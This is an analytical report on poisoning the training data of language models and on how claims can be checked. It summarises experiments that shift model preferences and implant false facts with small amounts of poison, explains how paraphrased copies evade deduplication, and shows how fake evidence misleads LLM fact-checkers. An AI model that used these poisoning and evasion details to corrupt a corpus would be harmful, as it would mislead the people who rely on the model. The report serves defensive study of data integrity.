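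### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger at several rates and model sizes, so their results can help separate the effect of the poison's share of the training data from the effect of the number of poisoned examples. They used three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one company, put 40 of them into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

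The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Clean models preferred the chosen company between 52% and 55% of the time. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size, measured before any post-training. The token counts are calculated from the training lengths.

| Parameters | Poison at 0.001% | Increase | Poison at 0.01% | Increase | Poison at 0.1% | Increase |
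|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 tokens | 3.0 | 260,000 tokens | 9.5 | 2.6 million tokens | 18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000 tokens | 4.7 | 600,000 tokens | 16.0 | 6 million tokens | 20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 tokens | 6.5 | 1 million tokens | 15.1 | 10 million tokens | 19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000 tokens | 11.1 | 2.8 million tokens | 17.6 | 28 million tokens | 20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens | 11.2 | 5.2 million tokens | 18.7 | 52 million tokens | 19.0 |

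Comparing models at the same poison rate can exaggerate how susceptible the larger ones are. At a rate of 0.001%, the largest model shifted by 11.2 points and the smallest by 3.0, but the largest had also trained on 20 times as much poison. When models of different sizes trained on similar amounts of poison, their preferences usually shifted by similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after 260,000 tokens of poison, and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points after 284,000, although the larger model had trained on eleven times as much clean text. One exception was the 150-million-parameter model, which shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 tokens, compared with 11.2 points for the largest model after 520,000.

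So the number of poison tokens predicts these shifts better than their share of the training data does, even without a trigger. This seems to conflict with the argument about competing text, because a larger corpus should also contain more text about these companies. Perhaps few web pages compare Citroen and Renault directly, so the poison had little competition at any corpus size. Or perhaps larger models learn more from each exposure, which could offset the dilution. Graf and colleagues increased model size and corpus size together, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

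The shifts also levelled off at around 20 points. Even with 52 million tokens of poison, the largest model preferred the chosen company only 71.5% of the time. The style of the poison made little difference at this stage. At a rate of 0.1%, plain text without question or speaker labels shifted preferences by 17 to 20 points. These are opinions about companies, though, and most of the questions have no settled answer. A model's preference may be easier to change than a fact it has seen stated many times.

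### Changing the ratio of false to true

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, directly varied how much true text competed with the false text. They continued pretraining finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements false.

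After training, Churina and colleagues asked the models about the facts in various ways and sorted the answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous. With 10% false statements, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports the rate of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false statements, but the detailed results support it only for the top of that range.

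The share of ambiguous answers hardly changed, mostly staying between 25% and 35%. The models replaced true answers with the planted ones rather than simply becoming less certain. They often switched abruptly after keeping their original preference for a long stretch of training. When all the statements were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues estimate this as about 100,000 tokens, although the batch size they report would make it closer to a million.

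At 50%, the new text supported both answers equally, but the models gave the planted one in less than a third of cases. The true statements from their original pretraining may still have influenced them. The 50% figure leaves those statements out, and nobody knows how many there were, so it understates how much true text the models had seen.

The change was partly reversible. Churina and colleagues used a technique called activation patching, copying a clean model's internal state at one layer into the poisoned model as it processed a question, then letting the rest of the poisoned model run as usual. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the later layers. Activation patching helps locate the damage, but it requires a clean copy of the model, and anyone who has one could use that instead.

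Comparing the true answer with a single false one can also make a model look more reliable than it is. The 59% that Krestnikov measured for random errors counts every error the model could have made. The same model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of cases when the only alternative was the particular error in its training data. A model that spreads probability over several wrong years can therefore prefer 1913 to 1931 while still giving 1913 a probability far below 100%.

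The percentages in *Layer of Truth* are much higher than the poison rates in the pretraining experiments because its continued training used no unrelated text. A rate of 90% there means that nine in ten statements about these facts were false. A corpus can have a tiny poison rate overall and still reach that level on one subject. If forty pages give the wrong opening year for the small bridge, 1931, and two give the correct year, 1913, about 95% of those pages are wrong. At 500 tokens a page, the forty wrong pages would make up less than a ten-millionth of one percent of a 22-trillion-token corpus.

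### Whether obscure facts need less poison

Fewer false statements are probably needed to mislead a model about an obscure fact than about a well-known one, for two reasons. The training data contains few true statements about an obscure fact, so a small number of false ones can form a majority. The model is also less likely to have learned the truth in the first place. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. It found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and it gave evidence that the relationship was causal.

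If this is right, most facts are vulnerable, because most of the knowledge in web-scale corpora appears infrequently (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*). But a model still needs repeated exposure to learn a claim about an obscure subject. Three pages with the wrong year for the bridge would outnumber two correct ones, and the model might still learn neither year. For a very obscure fact, the minimum number of exposures needed for learning probably matters more than the number of true statements.

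None of the five poisoning studies measured whether fewer false documents are enough to change a model's answer about an obscure fact. Measuring this would require knowing how often the corpus states each fact correctly, then adding false documents until the model changes its answer.

Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones or ones tied to a particular time. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that rarer facts are easier to change, but the evidence is weak. They tested only 52 facts, most of them well known, and did not count how often each had appeared in the models' original training data. The facts that held up best also include the cheetah being the fastest animal, which is common knowledge. And every fact was part of a small corpus about nothing else, so even a rare subject came up constantly.

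Slocum and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. They normally used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. When they grouped the claims by plausibility, they found that the model generally adopted false but conceivable claims, while claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were more likely to fail under scrutiny. They suggest that some claims may only have to override obscure knowledge with little support in the pretraining data, but they did not test obscurity separately from plausibility. The two can differ. The year 1931 is also plausible for a famous bridge, for example, but far more of the pretraining data would contradict it.

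How surprising a claim is may not have a simple effect either. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), models best retained new facts that were somewhat novel. They more readily forgot facts that fitted everything they already knew or were completely random. A slightly wrong date and an absurd one may therefore differ in how long a model retains them as well as in how easily it learns them.

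Researchers could test this directly with an open corpus. They could choose facts that appear in the corpus at different rates but have equally plausible false alternatives, such as the opening years of famous and obscure bridges. They could then add different numbers of false documents and train a model on each version of the corpus. If competition with true statements matters, the number of false documents needed to change the model's answer should rise roughly in proportion to the number of true statements. If the number needed stays about the same, the 250-document result would apply to false statements much more widely than the argument here suggests.

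### Why standard benchmarks miss it

Alber and colleagues report that the poisoned models in the medical experiment matched clean ones on the benchmarks researchers routinely use to evaluate medical language models, so those tests would not have alerted a developer to the poisoning. Their supplement lists two general tests, of word prediction and common sense, and several sets of medical questions, including some from professional licensing exams.

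One of those sets, MedQA, has 1,273 English test questions. If poisoning turned five correct answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. That is less than the standard error from the choice of questions alone, which is about 1.4 points for a model that gets about half the questions right. Another set, on professional medicine, has only 265 questions, which raises the standard error to about 3 points. Comparing a suspect model with a clean one question by question would be more sensitive, but a developer who has trained only one model has no clean one to compare it with. If no question touches the false claim, even a perfectly precise score would not reveal the poisoning.

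Small models may also have learned too little for these tests to detect a loss. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably guesses on many exam questions, and poisoning cannot remove facts it never learned. The clinical reviewers had a better chance of finding the harm because they read what the models wrote about the poisoned subjects.

Poisoning does sometimes affect benchmark scores. In *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining on poisoned data sharply lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation, while similar training without poison lowered them only modestly. Yet six of eight comparisons on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and HH-RLHF, a test of helpful and harmless behaviour, found no significant change. The largest model improved on a test of formal logic when 10% of the statements were false. A developer might see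 from a drop in HellaSwag that something had gone wrong in training, but not that the model now named Marseille as the capital of France.

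## Checking a claim against several sources

The obvious way for a curator to check a page that dates the bridge to 1931 is to look at other pages. Agreement between them is strong evidence if their authors researched the date separately, but if they copied it from one another, ten pages may be no better evidence than one.

### Tracing pages to their origins

A careful curator first isolates the claim to be checked. The sentence "In 1931 the council opened the stone bridge that replaced the ferry" contains separate claims about the year, the council, the stone and the ferry, and a source that confirms the ferry may not help with the year. To check the year, the curator looks for sources that date the opening. Searching for the bridge's opening date is better than searching for "bridge 1931", which would mostly return pages that give that year.

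The slow part is tracing each page to its origin, the earliest text whose author did not take the date from another text. Suppose a tourist guide, a cycling blog and a pub quiz all give 1931. The guide credits an encyclopedia, the blog repeats an odd phrase from the guide, and the quiz links to the blog. The curator should count these three pages as one source because they share an origin. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelling of the engineer's name on all three pages, also suggests that their authors didn't research the bridge separately.

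The curator should also look for sources that would have contradicted the claim if it were false. A map surveyed in 1920 would show the bridge if it opened in 1913, and only the ferry if the bridge opened in 1931. A local newspaper from 1913 might report the opening ceremony. One source like this can be stronger evidence than many recent web pages, because its author could not have copied the date from the web.

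### How much agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim $T$ after someone has seen evidence $E$:

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(T)\,P(E \mid T)}{P(T)\,P(E \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

$P(T)$ is the prior, the probability that the claim is true before seeing the evidence. $P(E \mid T)$ and $P(E \mid \text{not } T)$ are the probabilities of that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

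Let $T$ be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. If it could have opened in any of about a hundred years, the prior is 1%. Suppose also that a source gives 1931 with probability 0.9 if that is the true year and 0.1 if it is not. After one source, the probability of 1931 is:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 8\%$$

If three sources are independent, the probability that they all give 1931 is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ if the date is true and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ if it is false. Their agreement makes 1931 very likely:

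$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.729}{0.01 \times 0.729 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.00729}{0.00828} \approx 88\%$$

If two of the pages copied the third, they give 1931 whenever it does. The probability that all three give 1931 is then 0.9 if the date is true and 0.1 if it is false, the same as for one page, so the result is still about 8%.

Usually the curator doesn't know whether the pages share an origin. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all three do and an 80% chance that they are independent. The probability of agreement is then a weighted average of the two cases:

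$$\begin{aligned} P(E \mid T) &= 0.8 \times 0.729 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.7632 \\ P(E \mid \text{not } T) &= 0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.0208 \end{aligned}$$

The probability of 1931 is therefore:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.7632}{0.01 \times 0.7632 + 0.99 \times 0.0208} = \frac{0.007632}{0.028224} \approx 27\%$$

A modest chance of copying lowers the result from 88% to 27%, because three independent sources would hardly ever all give the same wrong year, while copies easily do. Copying accounts for 0.02 of the 0.0208 probability that all three sources agree on a wrong year.

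Finding more pages doesn't solve the problem. With ten agreeing pages and the same 20% chance that they all share an origin, the probability that 1931 is correct falls to about 19%. Ten independent sources that each give a true date nine times in ten would all agree only about 35% of the time, so unanimous agreement suggests copying. The curator learns more by tracing the three pages, which would move the estimate to 88% if they are independent or 8% if they share an origin.

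Dependence can also be partial. A blogger might copy 1931 from the guide but also glance at the date stone on the bridge. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution, with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, $k$ sources are worth this many independent ones, according to Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

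When the errors of different sources have a correlation of 0.5, three sources provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and no number of sources provides more than two independent ones would. Counting sources that share an origin as one is therefore cautious, but it can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source once in a task where the right probability was known exactly. When reports that shared a source label in fact had independent errors, two of the models followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the right probability.

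### Errors that become their own evidence

In circular reporting, information seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. Wikipedia can produce a version that is particularly hard to correct. Someone adds an unsourced error to an article, a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor later cites the journalist's article in support of the error. Anyone who then checks the footnote finds the same claim in a respectable newspaper.

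This happened with the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch. In 2009 someone wrongly changed it to 1991 in the watch's Wikipedia article, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. People who contacted primary sources repeatedly got the answer 1989, but the wrong year was hard to remove because the BBC is usually a reliable source. Editors restored 1989 only after an American television station reported on the mistake in 2019, which gave them a source to cite.

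The Alan MacMasters hoax began in February 2012, when a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source and mentioned that its article on toasters now named a friend of the lecturer's as the inventor. MacMasters was a student in the class. After the lecture, his friend Alex replaced the inventor's name with MacMasters's and wrote that MacMasters had invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

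A year later Alex created a separate article about this inventor, with a portrait edited to look like a Victorian photograph. Alex and other editors embellished the biography over the following years. It came to credit MacMasters with a part in the electric kettle and the lighting of the London Underground, and to claim that an early toaster had set fire to a woman's kitchen table. The article gave his dates as 1865 to 1927, placed him in a department at the University of Edinburgh and had a handful of citations, according to Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*.

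Museums, government bodies, books in several languages and newspapers including *The Scotsman* and the *Mirror* repeated the story. Alex and others then cited some of these sources as evidence for the article. A Scottish primary school devoted a day to MacMasters, and a chef made a dessert in his honour on a BBC cookery programme. When the Bank of England asked the public whom to put on the £50 note, his was one of 989 eligible names from 227,299 nominations. The Bank dropped him after extra checks, according to *Alan MacMasters*, a forum post about the BBC's coverage.

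The hoax lasted until July 2022. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a teacher in Kent mentioned the inventor in class, and Adam, a 15-year-old pupil who studied photography, looked up the article. He noticed that the portrait had been edited, and he posted about it on Reddit. A reader alerted a forum for critics of Wikipedia, and the forum's users worked out that the whole biography was fake.

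Tracing sources would have been a better way to expose the MacMasters hoax than counting them. By 2022, many sources described MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster. He had supposedly invented it in 1893, but none of those accounts could have dated from before February 2012, when the hoax began.

Even a weak hoax can spread to several sources. In May 2005 an unregistered user wrote two unsourced sentences on Wikipedia about an Australian Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens, probably a respelling of the name Jared Owens. The article survived for almost ten years. People translated it into French, Polish, Russian and Turkish and created an entry in the database Wikidata. A 2012 book on atheism listed the god among 500 that had fallen out of favour. Anyone who compared the five language editions of Wikipedia would have found that they agreed.

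### Copies that share no wording

Developers routinely remove duplicates from a corpus, which might seem to reduce every group of copies to one page. But the usual methods compare wording. One common measure breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates the share of runs that two texts have in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs, this similarity is:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

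"The stone bridge opened to traffic in 1931" and "Traffic first crossed the stone bridge in 1931" make almost the same claim, but they share no run of five words, so their similarity is zero. A translation may share nothing with the original except names and numbers.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, applied this measure to 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. This is probably an underestimate, because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Of 150 matching pairs, 52 were copies of the same news-agency story and 40 came from outlets with the same owner. Another 27 weren't copies and matched only because of standard text such as login notices.

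To see what the method misses, researchers made two altered versions of each of 200 articles. For the first, they removed the agency credit and the first line and cut the last 30%, as a newspaper might. The method matched 92% of these to the originals. For the second, they had a language model paraphrase each article, and the method matched none. Paraphrases by two other models gave the same result.

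They had more success comparing names, dates, numbers and quotations. If fewer than 40% of these details in the later article were new, they treated it as a copy. This caught 91% of one model's rewrites, and 74% when they told the model to add invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. But it caught only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had based on a common source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

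Comparing meanings does not easily solve the problem either, because independent reports of the same event mean much the same thing. Metales and colleagues tried several embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Independent reports scored nearly as similar to the original article as rewrites did. The problem is worse for a single sentence about the bridge, which contains little more than a name and a year. An independent source that agreed would contain the same two things.

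### Claims that nobody contradicts

When a search finds no page that disagrees with a claim, the value of that silence depends on how likely disagreement would have been. Suppose a search would turn up a contradicting source with probability $c$ if the claim were false, and never if it were true. Finding none multiplies the odds of the claim, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, by:

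$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

For a famous bridge, $c$ might be 0.9, because many people have written about its opening. Silence would then multiply the odds by ten and raise the earlier estimate of 27% to about 79%. Few people have written about the small bridge in the valley, so $c$ might be 0.05, and silence would raise the estimate only to about 28%.

When a false claim is about an invented subject, there may be no sources that contradict it. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and placed fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials on the web. There were no bad reviews of Apollo-9 because nobody had ever owned one. Several chatbots listed it among their top recommendations after the fake material appeared.

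The remedy is to ask what else should exist if the claim were true. A real fitness tracker would probably have a regulatory filing, a manufacturer with an address and shops that stock it. A real bridge would appear in council minutes and on maps. But many of these records are not online, so an automated search may not show whether a record doesn't exist or just hasn't been scanned.

### How automated checkers treat copies

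People cannot trace every doubtful claim in a large corpus, so a curator may want a language model to check them. Several experiments have tested whether models mistake copies of a claim for independent confirmation.

Metales and colleagues gave four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted when given reports.

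| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one wire story | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Adding two copies of a report led Llama 3.2 and phi4 to accept most of the claims, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to the note, but it also rejected every true claim that came with the note, although it had accepted most claims from a single report. It accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, which is a serious weakness if copies are easy to paraphrase.

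These are small or older models, but a newer one made a related mistake. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which came from the same clinical trial. In each of three cases, it picked out the paper from a separate trial ten times out of ten. But when it had to weigh the evidence for a claim, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five. Telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five to none in each of two further cases. These few cases suggest that a checker needs explicit instructions to use what it can recognise about its sources.

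Repetition can even outweigh a model's bias toward reliable sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented subjects, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models generally chose the government's version. When the social media version appeared twice, all the models switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single copy appeared under two users' names, the models still chose the government's version. The number of users behind the claim made little difference.

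The evidence is mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models it tested gave much less weight to exact repetitions than to new evidence. This tendency would help against reprints, but not necessarily against paraphrases. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases influenced models' answers, although larger models tended to be more stable.

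A safer approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles that seemed to be copies and showed phi4 the report from one article in each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57% to 9% for copied articles, and from 67% to 14% for articles that a model had rewritten. When the rewrites also contained invented details, it fell only to 34%. The share of true claims it accepted hardly changed, from 51% to 49%. The result for copied articles somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had found those copies with the same wording measure they used to group them.

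A fixed rule worked less well than a model that was given one report per group. In a simulation, Metales and colleagues used a rule that accepted any claim that seemed to have two separate origins. Each false claim had ten copies, and the detector caught each copy with probability 0.92. The probability that it missed at least one, which would then look like a second origin, was $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or about 57%, and the rule accepted that share of the false claims. An attacker could raise this probability by making more copies. The rule also rejected half the true claims, because they had only one origin.

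Checking a claim with several models gives less protection than checking it with the same number of independent sources. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test in which nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Models trained on the same web pages about the bridge could all give 1931 because of those pages.

### What cross-checking still catches

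Cross-checking works well on isolated errors. If scanning software misread 1913 as 1918 on one page, almost any other source would reveal the problem. The curator might not know at once which year was right, but would know to check the date. Known hoaxes are also easy to catch. According to *Attacks by Content* (2025), using earlier fact-checks is highly effective because misleading claims tend to recur.

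Checking a claim against several sources also makes an attacker's job harder. False evidence can mislead automated fact-checkers, however. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, reported significant drops in performance when they added fabricated documents or altered existing ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how the damage grew with the number of false documents. They gave fact-checking systems three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with false versions. The systems chose among six verdicts, from true to false, with an option for uncertain.

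The attack that did the most damage on average changed details such as dates and quantities in genuine documents. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the claims directly, its accuracy was 52.7% with no false documents, 39.2% with one, 30.4% with two and 8.8% with three. The largest drop came with the third, so even one honest document helped considerably. But this benefit depends on how the system weighs its evidence. When GPT-5.4 used a method that constructs arguments for and against a claim before reaching a verdict, a single false document reduced its accuracy from 51.7% to 9.2%.

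Looking for more evidence also helps. Bi and colleagues planted fake brands among about 72,000 real web pages. Two models recommended these brands less often when they could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open than when they had to answer after one search. But fake supporting evidence made the brands harder to reject. When warned about unreliable sources, ten models endorsed 28.6% of the fake brands they encountered if pages merely asserted the false claim, and 38.6% if the pages added apparent support such as ratings and certificates.

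The hardest case is collusion, in which two or more sources agree on a false claim and each write their own version. Metales and colleagues found that removing copies made almost no difference here, with phi4 accepting 61% of such claims instead of 62%. Collusion takes more work than copying, since the attacker needs several outlets that look unrelated and a separate article for each. Old records make the attack harder still, because someone can publish a hundred pages about the bridge in an afternoon, but changing a 1913 newspaper in a library is much harder.

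## Checking a claim against a trusted database

A program can look up a claim in a database that experts trust, which is much faster than tracing the claim to its origin. For the bridge, the database might be a national register that gives the opening year as 1913. In medicine, it is often a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".

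Daniel Alber and colleagues, who ran the vaccine poisoning experiment, also tested a check of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The check caught most of the harmful passages, but their figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

### How the medical screen works

The screen checks a model's answers, not its training corpus, and doesn't change the model's weights. A poisoned model therefore stays poisoned, and the screen only tries to stop its false answers from reaching anyone. It works with any model because it needs only the text of an answer. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the work, says it runs in nearly real time.

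First, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 turns each passage into triplets. Its instructions are to leave out relationships that are too vague and terms as general as "a medication", and to prefer a few reliable triplets to many doubtful ones.

The program then looks for the closest entries in the knowledge graph. It uses MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of the medical index PubMed, so it can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma" if the graph has only the second term. Approximate matching can also wrongly pair terms that look alike, so the program ignores approximate matches when the graph contains an exact one.

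Next, the program checks whether the graph contains the matched triplet as a whole. A graph might contain aspirin, haemorrhagic stroke and the relation "may treat" but no triplet that joins them. The program would then mark the claim that aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke as false.

Negations need a separate step because a knowledge graph lists almost only positive statements and the embedding model tends to match "does not treat" with "may treat". The program looks for a negation in the wording of the relation and reverses the verdict if it finds one. For "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it looks for the same triplet as before, doesn't find it, and correctly reverses "false" to "true".

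With $G$ for the set of triplets in the graph, and $s$, $r$ and $o$ for the subject, relation and object, the whole rule is:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{a positive claim passes if } & (s, r, o) \in G \\ \text{a negated claim passes if } & (s, r, o) \notin G \end{aligned}$$

The program flags everything else. Both lines treat a missing triplet as false, so the results depend heavily on what the graph contains. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph called the Biomedical Informatics Ontology System (BIOS). They removed synonyms, relying on the embedding model to recognise them, and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

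### What the error rates mean in use

When judging whole passages, the screen flagged 91.9% of the harmful ones (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). It judged 78.1% of all passages correctly (accuracy).

A hospital would also want to know how often the screen flags a harmless answer, and this follows from the same three numbers. Let $h$ be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen caught $0.919h$ and missed $0.081h$. Since the passages it caught were 80.3% of all those it flagged, its false alarms came to:

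$$\frac{0.919h}{0.803} - 0.919h \approx 0.225h$$

Misses and false alarms together make up the 21.9% of passages that the screen got wrong:

$$0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219, \qquad h \approx 0.71$$

About 71% of the test passages were harmful and about 29% were harmless. False alarms made up about 16% of all passages, so the screen flagged roughly 56% of the harmless ones.

The high share of harmful passages in the test makes the screen look better than it would in ordinary use. Alber and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 85.7%. A program that flagged every passage in the test would have scored about 83%.

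Real answers are much less often harmful. At the lowest poison rate in the experiment, 0.001% of training tokens, slightly over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, according to the technology site TechSpot. If the screen made errors at the same rates on 1,000 answers of which 70 were harmful, the result would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 525 | 589 |
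| Passed | 6 | 405 | 411 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 589 flags, or about 11%, would be correct. A flag would raise the probability that an answer was harmful only from 7% to 11%. A pass would be more informative, lowering that probability to about 1.4%. A hospital could reasonably use the screen to decide which answers a doctor should read first, but automatically blocking every flagged answer would remove more than half of the harmless ones.

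The same screen would work much worse on a training corpus, because poison is much rarer there. If 0.001% of documents were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 60,000 flagged documents would be harmful. The curator would also throw away most of the accurate medical text, which competes with the false statements.

### Facts that the database lacks

Most of these false alarms don't seem to come from the matching step. In one test, Alber and colleagues used triplets from the graph as true claims and shuffled other triplets to make false ones. The screen had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.988. Every true claim in this test was in the graph, and GPT-4 had nothing to extract. With real passages, some true claims are missing from the graph, and GPT-4 can make mistakes in extraction.

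A large database can still lack the facts that matter. Alber and colleagues also tried the Unified Medical Language System, or UMLS, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. A 2021 release held 21 million triplets, but most of what it offered for this purpose was synonyms, and no path led from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With the UMLS, recall rose to 0.945, but by the same calculation as before, the screen was flagging about 92% of the harmless passages.

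A checker that accepts claims missing from the database and flags only those the database contradicts will miss false claims about anything the database doesn't cover. How often a database can contradict a claim depends on the relation the claim states. A bridge has one opening year, so a register that gives 1913 contradicts a claim that the bridge opened in 1931. A drug can treat many diseases, and a list of those it is known to treat may be incomplete, so the list doesn't contradict a claim that the drug treats another disease.

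The strict rule can also let a false claim through when the graph is missing a fact, because of how the rule handles negations. Suppose the graph has no triplet for appendectomy and appendicitis. The screen would then flag the true statement that the operation treats appendicitis and pass the false statement that it does not. This matters because medical misinformation often denies that a treatment works. When Alber and colleagues added the negation step, precision on individual triplets rose from 0.797 to 0.824 and recall fell from 0.746 to 0.740. The step helped on balance in their test, but a graph with more gaps might give a different result.

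Careful curation tends to make a database's gaps larger. *The IUPHAR/BPS Guide to PHARMACOLOGY in 2026* describes a database of drugs and their targets whose curators add a compound only when they can confirm its chemical structure and find citable evidence for how it works, along with measurements of its interactions. These rules keep out many errors, but they must also keep out many true statements that nobody has yet documented so thoroughly. A screen that used this database would flag all of those statements.

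### What a triplet leaves out

A triplet leaves out the dose, the patient's age and the stage of a disease, so the check can miss a statement that is false only because of such a detail. For example, "Aspirin is a good treatment for a small child's headache" is dangerous advice, because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children. But when the statement is reduced to "aspirin, may treat, headache", it matches the graph and passes.

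NYU Langone gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An extraction program could turn a passage based on that study into "craniotomy, may treat, brain tumour". This triplet is true but omits the dangerous claim about anaesthesia. A passage that leaves out a serious side effect is harder still to catch, because an omission produces no triplet.

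Extraction programs also miss claims that would fit into a triplet. *MEDAKA* (2025) reports on a knowledge graph that language models compiled from medicine leaflets. People checked 3,549 of its triplets and found 34 wrong and 88 incomplete, about 3.4% in all. The program more often left relations out, missing 79 of the 619 stated in ten leaflets, or almost 13%. An omission does limited harm to a knowledge graph, which may pick up the relation from another leaflet, but in a screen the missed claim goes unchecked. The instruction to prefer quality to quantity probably makes such omissions more frequent.

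Better extraction might also prevent some false alarms. The supplement to the study by Alber and colleagues includes a version of the test labelled "manual", with a precision of 0.809, a recall of 0.930 and an accuracy of 0.855. These figures imply that the screen flagged about 22% of harmless passages instead of 56%. If "manual" means that people extracted the triplets, GPT-4's extraction caused many of the false alarms. However, the comparison is uncertain because only about half the passages in that version were harmful, so it probably used a different set of passages.

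The triplet "bridge, opened in, 1931" keeps everything that matters in the claim about the bridge. But if a page says the bridge reopened in 1931 after repairs, a program that leaves out the repairs will turn a true sentence into a false triplet.

### Errors that the corpus and the database share

A database is useful as a check only if it does not contain the same errors as the text being checked. BIOS is a doubtful choice because a program compiled it from PubMed abstracts and from full papers in PubMed Central, a public archive. The Pile, the corpus in the poisoning experiment, contains both collections. A false claim in a PubMed paper can therefore enter both the model and BIOS, in which case the screen will find that they agree.

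*BIOS* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that built the first release. The program found medical terms in the papers, grouped the synonyms and predicted the relation between two terms from a sentence that contained both. It accepted a relation if the predicted probability was above 0.5. It read each sentence separately, so it could not use a warning elsewhere in the paper, such as a note that the result came from mice.

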